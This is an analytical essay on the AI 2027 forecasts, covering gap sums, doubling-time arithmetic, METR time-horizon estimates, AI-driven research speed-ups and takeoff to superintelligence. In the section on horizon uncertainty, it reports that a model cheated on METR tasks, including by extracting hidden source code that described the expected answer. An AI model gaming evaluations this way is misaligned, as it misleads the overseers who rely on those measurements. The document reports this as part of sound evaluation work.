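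| Gap | What the system must newly manage | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Month-long coding projects with clear instructions and tests | 18 (2–144) | 16 (1–125) | 12.7 (1.7–48) |
| Engineering complexity | Changes across more than 500,000 lines of code | 3 (0.5–18) | 3 (0.5–18) | 11 (2.4–33.9) |
| Feedback loops | Vague instructions and no ready-made tests | 6 (0.8–45) | 3 (0.5–18) | 18.3 (1.7–58) |
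| Parallel projects | Several codebases that work together | 1.4 (0.5–4) | 1.2 (0.5–3) | 2 (0.7–5.3) |
| Specialisation | The exact projects of a leading AI company | 1.7 (0.5–6) | 0.4 (0.1–2) | 2.4 (0.5–4.7) |
| Cost and speed | 30 times as many agents as engineers, each 30 times faster | 6.9 (1–48) | 6 (1–36) | 13.5 (4.5–36) |
| Other | Anything the list leaves out | 5.5 (1–30) | 3 (0.5–18) | 14.7 (2–58.8) |
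| Sum of medians | | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

Cost and speed account for 16% to 18% of each sum. This is the second-largest gap for Lifland and Jurkovic, after time horizon. FutureSearch estimates a larger gap, but feedback loops and "other" contribute more to its longer total.

Lifland and Jurkovic had better data for the time horizon gap and the cost and speed gap than for the others. Lifland estimated the feedback gap, for example, by multiplying three guessed ranges: 1 to 18 months for removing intermediate feedback, a factor of 2 to 10 because real work is even harder to evaluate, and a factor of 10% to 50% for the share of the work that earlier milestones would leave undone. He asked o3-mini for the product and adopted its answer of roughly 0.8 to 45 months. If the three ranges are independent 80% intervals of lognormal quantities, the 80% interval for the product is about 0.7 to 27 months,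 with a median of 4.2 months instead of 6.

The months in the table are months of progress at the 2024 rate. In each of thousands of runs, the simulation draws a value for every gap, adds them up, and then shortens the total to allow for AI's help with research. The draws have a correlation of 0.7, because Lifland and Jurkovic thought that if one gap proved hard to close, the others probably would too. A run in which cost falls slowly therefore tends to close the other gaps slowly as well.

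In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, the pseudonymous physicist titotal adds up Lifland's figures and points out that the median of these totals is larger than the sum of the medians. Suppose two gaps each have an equal chance of taking 2, 6 or 18 months. Their medians add up to 12. If the gaps always move together, the total is 4, 12 or 36 months, and its median is also 12. If they are independent, there are nine equally likely combinations, and the median total is 20 because five of them include an 18-month gap and so last at least 20 months.

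A correlation of 0.7 lies between these extremes. If all seven of Lifland's gaps are lognormal, an approximate calculation gives a median total of a little over 50 months, whereas the medians add up to 42.5. Removing the cost and speed gap would lower the median total by about 10 months, more than the gap's own median of 6.9, because the gap's long upper tail also raises the total.

### Does adding the gaps count time twice?

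AI systems will get cheaper while developers are still working on the earlier gaps. The cost gap may therefore be partly closed by the time developers reach it, and adding it in full would then count some months twice.

Whether to add the full 17.7 months for the 30-fold advantage depends on how much more computation each harder milestone takes. Suppose a system can do month-long projects with clear instructions at human cost, and a year later the same work costs a tenth as much. The next milestone requires the system to work from vague instructions. If that takes ten times as many tokens, the new system is back at human cost, and adding the full 17.7 months is correct. If it takes only twice as many tokens, the new system is already five times cheaper than a person. The remaining factor of 6 takes about 9 months if costs keep falling tenfold a year.

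The milestones require the system to work at human cost and speed. If we read this as a maximum cost and a minimum speed, a system can pass them by a wide margin. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed such a margin in the time-horizon method but not here, although both methods rely on METR's doubling times. If the systems that pass the earlier milestones keep a fivefold lead in cost and speed, the 6.9-month estimate is about 3.3 months too long.

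The forecasters allowed for overlap in some of the other gaps. Lifland first estimated the engineering complexity gap at 6 months, then halved it because he thought systems would learn to handle longer code faster if nothing else about the task became harder at the same time. He also reduced the feedback gap because he expected work on large projects to have already solved much of the problem. He describes no such reduction for cost and speed.

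*Superhuman Coders in AI 2027* says in a footnote that developers can close the gaps one after another or in parallel, and refers readers to the original method, which adds the times for each gap. If developers closed the cost gap entirely in parallel with the others, and the others took longer, Lifland's sum would fall from 42.5 to 35.6 months. That 6.9-month difference is the largest possible double count in the sum of medians.

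A separate delay probably remains, because Redwood Research's analysis of METR's runs implies that AI systems can do something expensively before they can do it cheaply, even though costs fall throughout. Adding that delay once, after the date when a system can do the work at human cost, doesn't double-count anything.

The sum could also be too low. METR's doubling times come from runs that mostly cost far less than a person's work, so they don't show how long an expensive new ability takes to become affordable. If Jurkovic is right that the first capable systems will cost 10 to 100 times as much as an engineer, and costs fall tenfold a year, they would take one to two years to reach human cost. The earlier milestones require systems to reach human cost, but a forecast that extrapolates their dates from cheap runs allows no time for costs to fall.

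## How sensitive is the estimate to the starting point and the growth rate?

The AI 2027 forecasters used the same formula, but their estimates for different cases ranged from about four months to about three years. The differences come from the inputs, and the formula shows how much each one matters.

Suppose the gap factor G is really twice as large as a forecaster thought. Because log2(2G) = log2(G) + 1, the time becomes

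D × log2(2G) = D × log2(G) + D.

Doubling the gap adds one doubling time, D, to the estimate, whether the gap is 6 or 27,000. Starting half as far along has the same effect, because it doubles the remaining gap. But if the doubling time is twice as long as the forecaster thought, the whole estimate doubles. At a tenfold improvement a year, the doubling time is 3.6 months, so a gap of 30 takes 17.7 months to close and a gap of 60 takes 21.3. With a doubling time of 7.2 months, the gap of 30 takes 35 months.

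Yearly improvement factors make growth rates look further apart than they are. Doubling the doubling time reduces the yearly factor to its square root, and halving the doubling time squares it. Progress half as fast as 10-fold a year is therefore 3.2-fold a year, and progress twice as fast is 100-fold. The highest yearly factor in the table below is 200 times the lowest, but the longest time in each row is only about 4 times the shortest.

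| Gap factor | 5-fold a year | 10-fold | 50-fold | 200-fold | 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 13 months | 9 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 30 | 25 | 18 | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| 180 | 39 | 27 | 16 | 12 | 9 |
| 900 | 51 | 35 | 21 | 15 | 12 |
| Added by each doubling of the gap | 5.2 | 3.6 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 1.2 |

An error in the starting point matters about as much as an error in the growth rate when the gap is small, but the growth rate matters more when the gap is large. At a tenfold improvement per year, a sixfold gap takes 9.3 months to close. Doubling the gap adds 3.6 months, and halving the annual improvement factor to 5 adds 4 months. For a 900-fold gap, doubling the gap still adds 3.6 months, but halving the improvement factor adds 15. If the gap takes t years to close, a small percentage error in the improvement factor moves the date t times as far as the same percentage error in the gap. The two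 errors therefore matter equally when the gap takes one year to close.

Most estimates for the 30-fold advantage are between half a year and two years, so both inputs matter. The next table starts with a 30-fold advantage and growth of tenfold a year, then changes one disputed input at a time.

| Disputed input | Values | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Head start in cost and speed | None, or fivefold | 18 or 9 |
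| Whether speed and copies each need their own factor of 30 | Gap of 30 or 900 | 18 or 35 |
| Cost of the first capable system | Equal to a person's, or 10 to 100 times higher | 18, or 30 to 42 |
| Yearly fall in the cost of complete benchmark runs | 13-fold to 5-fold | 16 to 25 |
| Yearly fall in token prices | 900-fold to 9-fold | 6 to 19 |

Better price studies could therefore narrow the estimate by perhaps ten months. Using a gap of 900 instead of 30 moves it by almost 18 months, and price data can't settle which gap to use because that depends on what the forecaster decides to count.

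### An example from METR

The rate matters more for time horizons, where the gaps have been larger. In an appendix to their 2025 paper, Kwa and colleagues start from OpenAI's o1, which had a 50% time horizon of 39 minutes, and ask when AI will reach one working month, or 167 hours. That is 257 times as long, or 8 doublings, which would take 4.8 years from o1's release in December 2024 at 218 days per doubling. A doubling time twice as long would add another 4.8 years, but if o1's true horizon were half as long, that would add only 0.6 years. A tenfold error in the horizon would move the date by only about two years.

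Both inputs have changed a lot since then. In March, METR (2026) put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 11 hours and 59 minutes. In May, it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on its current tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

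At 218 days per doubling, o1's 39 minutes would have grown to about 5 hours by September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. A 40-hour week is eight times as long. METR has since changed its tasks, so the comparison is rough, but an error in o1's horizon can hardly explain an eightfold difference, so the doubling time was too long.

A one-month horizon is only two doublings away from 40 hours, which would take about 7 months at the current rate. A doubling time twice as long would add another 7 months, and a starting horizon half as long would add 3.6. The error in the starting point now matters half as much as the error in the rate, up from an eighth as much in the 2025 example.

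### How well is the current horizon known?

METR estimates a time horizon by fitting a curve to the model's success rate on tasks of different lengths:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the time a task takes a person, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. In its March analysis, METR found that the largest uncertainty is which tasks the test happens to include. This often changes the horizon by a factor of 2 in either direction, which is one doubling. When METR left out its public tasks, for example, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to 7 hours and 11 minutes, mainly because the model had done very well on a few public research-engineering tasks. That difference is about three-quarters of a doubling, or a little under three months at the current rate.

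The estimate also depends on the shape of the fitted curve. Models occasionally fail tasks that take people only a few minutes, and these failures make the curve flatter. As a test, METR changed Opus 4.6's data so that it succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because the curve became steeper, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours. So failures on easy tasks make a forecast based on the 50% horizon too early and one based on the 80% horizon too late.

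The human times are uncertain too. METR (2026) had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks in its test that take eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. Some of the longest tasks are probably shorter than METR thinks, since the highest values in noisy data tend to be overestimates. One correction for this would cut the 50% horizons of the best models by about 30%, though METR couldn't rule out any cut from zero to 60%. A 60% cut would add 1.3 doublings.

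Some models also cheat. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the model's measured horizon depended heavily on how its cheating attempts were treated. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the trend than in any single model's horizon. If the tasks are unusually easy for AI, every model's horizon is too long, but the doubling time stays the same as long as the error is similar for old and new models. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. The correction cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and older models' by less, so it also slightly lengthened the estimated doubling time.

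### The rate depends on the period

A forecaster who takes the doubling time from past data must decide how far back to go. METR's January 2026 table gives doubling times for three periods. The last two columns apply them to Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in November 2025 with a horizon of 320 minutes, about 1/31 of a working month.

| Models released since | Doubling time | Time to a one-month horizon | Date |
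|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 32 months | July 2028 |
| 2023 | 131 days | 21 months | September 2027 |
| 2024 | 89 days | 14 months | February 2027 |

The dates differ by almost a year and a half, although the model and the data series are the same. The choice of tasks also affects the growth rate. On METR's older set of tasks, the doubling time was 165 days since 2023 and 109 days since 2024. The new set lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend steeper. A few more months of data made less difference. A dashboard by the writer Dror Poleg, which uses METR's results up to April 2026, gives 188 days over the whole series and 129 since 2023.

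A growth rate estimated over a long period draws on more models, so one unusual result affects it less, but it averages over years in which companies built models quite differently. A rate estimated over a short period better reflects present methods but draws on few models. Kwa and colleagues based their trend for 2024 and 2025 on seven models and had little confidence in it.

To test how much their forecast depends on noise in the data, they also altered the data at random 10,000 times and recalculated the date of a one-month horizon each time. The central estimate was mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. Using only the 2024–2025 trend moved the central estimate to 2027. That shift is about as large as the full width of the interval, so an interval calculated from a single period leaves out much of the uncertainty.

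Extrapolating an 89-day doubling time assumes that whatever shortened it will continue, so the choice of doubling time should depend on why progress sped up and whether the cause will last. Kwa and colleagues suggest that progress sped up because companies began training models to carry out long sequences of actions. This training might keep producing gains, or it might be a one-time boost that ends once developers have made the easy improvements. Kwa and colleagues also expect companies to eventually find it harder to keep increasing computing power, which would slow the trend.

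In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026), Kokotajlo shortened his median doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon he thinks an Automated Coder (AC) needs, from three years to one. Starting from an 80% horizon of about one hour, roughly that of Opus 4.6, the simple formula gives 69 months with Kokotajlo's old inputs and 44 with his new ones. The faster rate accounts for 19 months of the difference and the lower requirement for 6. His actual median for the AC moved less, from late 2029 to mid-2028, and comes from a model that also lets the doubling time shrink along the way.

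### Has progress sped up?

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether the recent increase in the rate of AI progress is more than noise. It used four measures: Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks into one score; METR's 50% time horizon on a logarithmic scale; an index of mathematics tests; and WeirdML V2, a set of machine-learning programming tasks. It fitted eight curves to each measure, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a particular date.

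A more flexible curve nearly always fits past data better, so Epoch judged the curves by how well they predicted later results. It fitted each curve to the early data, compared its predictions with the results from the following six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process.

On three of the four measures, a single straight line since 2023 predicted worse than curves that allow for acceleration, and a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others, predicted best. Reasoning models started with a one-time jump and then improved two to three times faster. On the fourth measure, WeirdML V2, a single straight line did best. Models get only five attempts at each WeirdML task and can't use outside tools, and developers haven't focused their recent training on such conditions. But Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models,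 so it might have missed a change.

These tests make the doubling time since 2019 a poor guide to the present rate of progress in programming. They don't provide a replacement, because several accelerating curves predicted about equally well but lead to very different forecasts. If the two straight lines are right, progress has moved to a new constant rate and the formula still works with a shorter doubling time. If one of the steeper curves is right, the doubling time keeps shrinking and any constant rate gives too late a date. The three measures on which progress sped up consist mostly of mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer and developers can easily reward correct work, so progress on vague or open-ended tasks may not have sped up as much.

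METR investigated progress inside Anthropic in autumn 2026. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI), METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times. At twice the earlier rate, a gap that would have taken 12 months to close would take 6, and the interval gives a range of about 4 to 9 months.

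In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam argues that forecasts based on METR's trend greatly overestimate what AI can do in real research. He cites OpenAI's data on its internal tasks, where the 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. These data cover only four months at one company, a shorter period than METR's, but OpenAI's tasks are closer to the work of a superhuman coder (SC) than benchmark questions are. Neither result measures how fast costs fall, so a forecaster can't apply either one directly to the 30-fold cost gap.

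### Why an uncertain rate lengthens the average wait

Suppose a forecaster thinks that costs are equally likely to fall 10-fold or 1,000-fold a year. Closing a 30-fold gap takes 17.7 months at the slow rate and 5.9 months at the fast one, so the expected wait is 11.8 months. At 100-fold a year, the midpoint of the two rates on a logarithmic scale, closing the gap takes 8.9 months. Using the midpoint rate instead of averaging the two times therefore underestimates the expected wait by about three months.

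The reason is that time equals ln(G) divided by ln(r), and slowing down costs more time than speeding up saves. A driver who covers 60 miles at 30 miles an hour takes two hours. At 45, the trip is 40 minutes shorter, but at 15 it is two hours longer. In general, if ln(r) is equally likely to be a fraction d above or below its central value, the average wait is

1 / (1 − d²)

times the wait at the central value. For 10-fold and 1,000-fold a year, d is one half and the average is a third longer. If d is 0.9, the average is more than five times as long, because the slow case then involves almost no progress.

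Uncertainty about the gap doesn't have this effect. If the gap is equally likely to be 15 or 60, the wait at tenfold growth a year is either 14.1 or 21.3 months. The average is 17.7 months, exactly the wait for a gap of 30.

When only the growth rate is uncertain, the median wait is the wait at the median rate. In a larger simulation, making an input uncertain can also move the median. In May 2025, Lifland made the share of AI progress that comes from better software uncertain, where his model had previously held it fixed. This delayed the median date of the SC by 3 months in one of the two forecasting methods and by 2 months in the other.

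Slow rates of improvement explain why the published intervals extend to such long times. For a 30-fold gap, the upper end of 36 months that Jurkovic and FutureSearch chose corresponds to a 3.1-fold improvement a year. That rate is plausible, since Gundlach and colleagues later estimated that better algorithms alone reduce the cost of a fixed benchmark score by about 3-fold a year. At 3-fold a year, a 30-fold gap would take 37 months to close, but Jurkovic and FutureSearch gave only a 10% chance that it would take longer than 36 months.

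### Is the lognormal curve justified?

The lognormal shape that Lifland and Jurkovic gave most of their intervals has some justification. If the gap factor is known exactly and ln(r) is lognormal, the waiting time is lognormal too. Epoch AI's price trends are roughly consistent with this shape. At their slowest, median and fastest rates of 9-, 50- and 900-fold a year, a 30-fold gap takes 18.6, 10.4 and 6 months to close. The geometric mean of the longest and shortest times is 10.6 months, close to the middle value. But those two times differ only by a factor of 3, while the ends of Lifland's interval differ by a factor of 48, so most of the width of his interval must have another source.

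The estimate depends partly on the chance that the first capable system is already fast and cheap. In that case there is no wait, which a lognormal distribution can't represent. Suppose there is a 25% chance of no wait and a 75% chance of a 30-fold gap that closes at tenfold a year. The median wait is then 17.7 months and the average is 13.3 months, whereas the average of a lognormal distribution is always above its median.

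The median of the lognormal is the geometric mean of the interval's two ends, so it is also surprisingly sensitive to the low end. Raising Lifland's lower end from 1 month to 2 would raise the median from 6.9 months to 9.8, while raising the upper end from 48 months to 49 would add only about two days. A forecaster who can't say whether the shortest plausible wait is one month or two is therefore unsure of the median by almost three months.

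Outside the interval, the probabilities come entirely from the lognormal curve, not from Lifland's judgement. He gave a 10% chance of a wait longer than 48 months but didn't say how much longer. Under the curve, those longer waits account for about 13 of the 22 months of his average wait. The curve also implies a 1% chance that the step takes more than 19 years. For a 30-fold gap, costs would then fall by about 16% a year, more slowly than they would from cheaper hardware alone. A delay that long would need some other cause, such as experiments that can't be made shorter.

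FutureSearch's answers allow a direct check, because its forecasters published medians that differ from the geometric means of their intervals. For the step to working without ready-made tests, they gave a median of 18.3 months and a range of 1.7 to 58 months, which has a geometric mean of 9.9. Lifland and Jurkovic modelled six of the seven gaps as lognormal, all except the time horizon, and FutureSearch's stated median is higher than the geometric mean for all six. The stated medians add up to 62 months and the geometric means to 46.

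The way FutureSearch combined its two forecasters' answers may explain some of the difference. But if the simulation used only the ends of each interval, as Lifland and Jurkovic describe, it removed about 16 months from the sum of FutureSearch's medians, more than the 13.5 months FutureSearch estimated for cost and speed.

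## What if AI speeds up the progress that closes the gap?

A constant growth rate makes sense as long as researchers work at a constant pace. But forecasters expect AI to take over AI research, among other jobs. If AI speeds up that research, costs fall faster and time horizons grow faster before the gap closes. The doubling time then shrinks, so the constant-rate formula gives too late a date.

### The speed explosion

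In November 1996 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became one of the best-known writers on the dangers of AI, put an early version of this argument to a mailing list. Computing power, he wrote, doubles every two years. He then proposed that a doubling really takes two "subjective" years, meaning two years of the researchers' own working time, so researchers who think twice as fast need only one calendar year. Suppose AI systems as capable as people take over the design of the chips they run on. The first doubling takes two years, the second one year, the third six months, and the whole series adds up to

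2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years.

Infinitely many doublings fit into those four years, so in theory computing power becomes infinite. Yudkowsky used the same series in his essay "Staring Into the Singularity", which he announced to the list that month. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) quotes it as an example of a "speed explosion" and traces the idea to a 1985 article by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. He distinguishes a speed explosion from an intelligence explosion, in which AI designs smarter AI, not just faster AI, because either could happen without the other.

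A forecaster can estimate the time needed to cross a finite gap without assuming that speed becomes infinite. Becoming 30 times faster takes 4.9 doublings, or 9.8 years at a constant two years each. In Yudkowsky's series it takes 4 × (1 − 1/30) = 3.9 years. The first doubling takes more than half of that time, before the feedback has any effect.

Another message to the list, *Nanotechnology*, used doublings of eighteen months, which shortens the four years to three. It put the human brain at 10^17 operations a second and the computers of the time at 10^12. That gap is a factor of 100,000, or 16.6 doublings, which take 25 years at a constant rate. Adding those 25 years and the final three to 1996 gives late 2024, and the message's own date is "approximately 2025".

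The argument assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of researchers' time. This requires both that research speeds up in proportion to how fast the researchers think and that doublings don't get harder. The economist Robin Hanson asked Yudkowsky for a more detailed argument for this assumption, and added that computing power isn't the same as intelligence. Another member of the list, Eugene Leitl, denied that computing power was still doubling every two years.

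The first claim fails if part of the work can't go faster. Suppose designers spend 18 of the 24 months thinking and 6 building and testing new chips. As their thinking speeds up, successive doublings take 24, 15, 10.5 and 8.25 months, but none takes less than 6. Growth approaches four times its original speed but never becomes infinite. Yudkowsky himself later asked in *Sustained Strong Recursion* what would happen if Intel's engineers received computers from ten years in the future, and doubted that chips would improve proportionally faster. Similarly, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that mathematics and computer science will speed up more than fields with slow or expensive experiments, such as particle physics and drug development.

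The second claim can fail even if nobody has to wait for factories to be built. Suppose each doubling takes k times as much work as the one before, while the researchers doing it are twice as fast. Each doubling then takes k/2 times as long as the last. If k is 1, the total is Yudkowsky's four years. If k is 1.5, each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the last, and the total is eight years. If k is 2, every doubling takes two years, which is ordinary exponential growth. If k is above 2, progress slows down even though the researchers keep getting faster.

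By 1998 Yudkowsky described the argument as an illustration of positive feedback rather than a plausible scenario, because nothing justified an endless series of doublings at a constant rate of work. He still expected explosive progress from smarter AI and from new technologies such as nanotechnology. Chalmers agreed that physics limits speed, but thought the limit was probably far above human speed. He also thought that software held AI back more than hardware did, which made hardware trends a poor guide to dates.

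### Months of progress at the 2024 rate

The AI 2027 forecasters focused mainly on feedback through software. As Kokotajlo and Lifland explain, a company can use a better algorithm almost immediately, while a better chip takes a long time to produce in quantity. They measure the feedback with a progress multiplier, the factor by which AI speeds up AI progress. If a company makes as much progress on algorithms in one week with AI as it would in five weeks without it, the multiplier is 5. The comparison assumes almost no growth in computing power in either case.

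If AI speeds up progress by a constant multiplier, and that multiplier applies to everything that drives the trend, the new waiting time is the old one divided by the multiplier. For example, if better algorithms cut costs 3-fold a year, a 30-fold gap takes 37 months to close. With a multiplier of 5, costs would fall 3^5-fold, or 243-fold, a year, and the gap would close in 7.4 months.

In practice the multiplier would rise while developers were closing the gap, so Lifland and Jurkovic measured the gaps in months of progress at the 2024 rate. Lifland's 6.9 months for cost and speed is therefore an amount of progress, and the calendar time it takes depends on how fast AI is progressing by then. Their simulation works through the total one day at a time, and as the multiplier rises, each day covers more than a day's worth of progress at the 2024 rate.

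They assumed that half of AI progress in 2024 came from algorithms and half from computing power, and that AI speeds up only the algorithmic half. The overall speed-up is therefore the average of 1 and the multiplier on algorithmic progress. Lifland's median estimate of that multiplier for a superhuman coder (SC) was 8.5, with an 80% interval from 2.5 to 40, and Jurkovic's was 5.5. With a multiplier of 8.5, overall AI progress would be (8.5 + 1)/2 = 4.75 times as fast.

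Between the start and the SC, the multiplier depends on the share of the total distance already covered. Suppose it starts at 1.1. Lifland and Jurkovic meant to interpolate the part above 1, which grows from 0.1 to 7.5 by equal percentages. Halfway there, the multiplier should be

1 + 0.1 × (7.5/0.1)^(1/2) = 1.87.

Their code left out the step of subtracting 1 and adding it back, so it calculated

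1.1 × (8.5/1.1)^(1/2) = 3.06.

| Share of the distance covered | Intended multiplier | Multiplier in the code |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 25% | 1.29 | 1.83 |
| 50% | 1.87 | 3.06 |
| 75% | 3.55 | 5.10 |
| 100% | 8.50 | 8.50 |

The two curves agree at both ends, so checking only those points wouldn't reveal the mistake. Between them, the code overstated how much AI speeds up progress. Lifland's medians add up to 42.5 months, which the intended curve shortens to 27.6 months of calendar time and the curve in the code shortens to 22.3. In the full simulation, which includes much longer gaps and slows the growth of computing power from 2029, Lifland and Jurkovic estimate that the error changed the median date by about 9 months. They disclosed it in December 2025.

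On the intended curve, the first half of the distance takes 18 months and the second half a little over 9. Most of the time passes while the multiplier is still small, so the total depends more on the starting multiplier than on the final one. Lowering the final multiplier from 8.5 to 5 adds less than three months. Jurkovic guessed that chatbots and coding assistants had sped up algorithmic progress by 3% to 30%, and raising the starting multiplier from 1.03 to 1.30 shortens the total from about 31 months to about 24.

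The order in which the gaps close also affects how long each one takes. The cost and speed gap closes second to last, when the multiplier has already passed 3, so it takes about 2.8 months instead of 6.9. If developers closed it first, it would take 6.4 months. Adding 6.9 months to the date of a human-level system would therefore give a different forecast from Lifland's.

The physicist titotal tested the original equation by extending it back to 2022, where it gives a multiplier of about 0.6. That would mean progress had sped up by well over half in three years, far more than Jurkovic's guess of 3% to 30%. The intended version doesn't have this problem, because its multiplier gets closer to 1 in earlier years but never falls below it. But agreement with a guess about the past isn't evidence for the figure of 8.5, which describes a system that nobody had built.

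These speed-ups greatly affect the forecast dates. When titotal removed them from Lifland's original simulation of the gaps, the median arrival date of the superhuman coder (SC) was four years later. The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model puts the full automation of coding about 3 to 5 years later than the previous model did. The forecasters attribute much of that change to the new model's smaller speed-ups before coding is fully automated.

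### Doubling times that shrink by assumption

In some runs of the simulation, the AI 2027 forecasts also include a second kind of acceleration, in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less progress than the one before. This doesn't depend on AI helping researchers. Lifland and Jurkovic include it because longer tasks may require few new skills. A person who can manage a one-month project can probably manage a two-month one, while going from one day to two may be a bigger step.

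If the first doubling takes T months and each one is shorter than the last by a fraction a, then n doublings take

t = (T/a) × (1 − (1 − a)^n).

As n grows, the last term approaches zero and the total approaches T/a. If a is 10% and the first doubling takes 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings take 45 months in total, ten times as long as the first. Yudkowsky's argument uses the same series with a equal to 50%, so his total was twice the first doubling time.

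A long critique by titotal centres on the curve's odd properties. Since the total can never exceed 45 months, one could start from a horizon of a nanosecond, require one of a trillion years, and still get an SC before the end of 2029. A Reddit user had tried something similar in the forecasters' code, changing the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely date for the SC was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035 because not every run uses this curve.

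The formula shows how little the starting point matters.

| Starting horizon | Required horizon | Constant doubling time of 4.5 months | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 45 months | 29 months |
| 15 minutes | 10 years (Lifland) | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 10 years | 234 months | 45 months |

At a constant rate, halving the starting horizon always adds one doubling time. Here the first doubling takes 4.5 months wherever the series starts, and each later one is shorter, so the extra doubling comes at the end, where it adds only about 0.8 months for Lifland's requirement. The required horizon matters much less for the same reason. Lifland's was 80 times as long as Jurkovic's, but the difference adds less than eight months.

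Lifland replied that the probability of such a curve depends on the starting horizon, because the arguments for it are stronger for long tasks than for short ones. A forecaster who assumes a much lower starting horizon should therefore also give the curve a lower probability. This resolves the nanosecond example. If the doubling time depends on task length and falls to 4.5 months only at 15 minutes, earlier doublings must have taken longer, and getting from 15 nanoseconds to 15 minutes would take about 159 years.

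The reply is weaker in the realistic cases. For a forecaster who starts at 15 minutes, the date still depends mainly on two assumed numbers, T and a. If each doubling is 5% shorter, reaching Lifland's 10-year horizon takes 51 months, and if each is 15% shorter, it takes 28. The April forecast fixed a at 10% in every run that used the curve. Past data can't determine a. When titotal fitted two accelerating curves to METR's results, both matched the data about equally well, but by 2030 one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

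The argument about skills is also open to doubt. Language models learn from examples, and titotal points out that the internet has far more tutorials for short tasks than for year-long ones. An amateur following instructions may be able to do a week-long task, but a year-long one may need someone with years of experience. In that case, longer tasks could get harder to reach.

The two kinds of acceleration combine, because the shrinking doubling times are measured in months of progress at the 2024 rate. A multiplier that rises from 1.1 to 8.5 on the intended curve shrinks every total to 65% of its length. Lifland's 73 months at a constant doubling time become 48, and the 37 months with shrinking doubling times become 24. So even the runs the forecasters call exponential grow faster than exponentially in calendar time.

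### The May 2025 revision

In May 2025 Lifland changed both forecasting methods. The predicted date moved 18 months later in the method that extrapolates time horizons and 15 months later in the method that adds up gaps.

| Method | Median for the SC in April | Median in May | 80% interval in May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolating time horizons | August 2027 | February 2029 | April 2026 to 2052 |
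| Adding up gaps | December 2028 | March 2030 | February 2026 to 2095 |

The largest change added diminishing returns to research. In the original version, a multiplier of 5 always produced five times as much algorithmic progress. In the revised version, each doubling of the total research effort ever spent produces the same amount of progress. If a field has accumulated ten years of effort, the next doubling takes ten more and the one after that takes twenty, so researchers have to keep getting faster to keep progress steady. This change alone delayed the median by 13 months in the first method and 8 in the second.

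Lifland also replaced the fixed probability that doubling times shrink with a schedule. They now shrink from the start in 25% of runs, and in the other runs the chance that they start shrinking rises as the horizon grows. This change moved the first method's forecast 5 months later and the second's 1 month earlier. By titotal's reading of the code, around 90% of runs eventually switch to shrinking doubling times. The schedule fits Lifland's view that the arguments for shrinking doubling times are stronger for long tasks. But the forecasters had cited the recent rise in METR's growth rate as a sign of acceleration, and that rise no longer supports the model in most runs, because doubling times in those runs haven't yet started to shrink.

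Despite the later medians, the most likely year hardly changed. It went from 2026 to 2027 in the first method, and from 2027 to a near tie between 2027 and 2028 in the second.

### From the superhuman coder to superintelligence

Kokotajlo and Lifland used the progress multiplier again to estimate what happens after the SC. Their takeoff forecast has three more milestones. The Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) matches the best human researchers in skill and, in this forecast, also has the SC's 30-fold advantages in speed and copies. The superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) is better than the best human researchers, by a gap twice as large, measured in doublings, as the gap between those researchers and the median researcher at their company. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is far better than the best person at every mental task.

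For each step, they first estimated how many years people would need without any help from AI, on a fixed supply of chips. They then let the multiplier rise exponentially across the step, from its value at the first milestone to its value at the second. If people alone would need H years and the multiplier rises from m₁ to m₂, the calendar time is

t = H × (1/m₁ − 1/m₂) / ln(m₂/m₁).

From the SC to the SAR, H is 4 years and the multiplier rises from 5 to 25. The step takes 4 × (0.2 − 0.04) / 1.609 = 0.40 years, or 4.8 months. It would take 9.6 months at a constant multiplier of 5 and just under 2 months at 25. The coding error would hardly matter here, because subtracting 1 makes little difference to multipliers this large.

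| Step | Years for people alone | Multiplier | Time by the formula | Published median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SC to SAR | 4 | 5 to 25 | 0.40 years | 0.3 years |
| SAR to SIAR | 19 | 25 to 250 | 0.30 years | 0.3 years |
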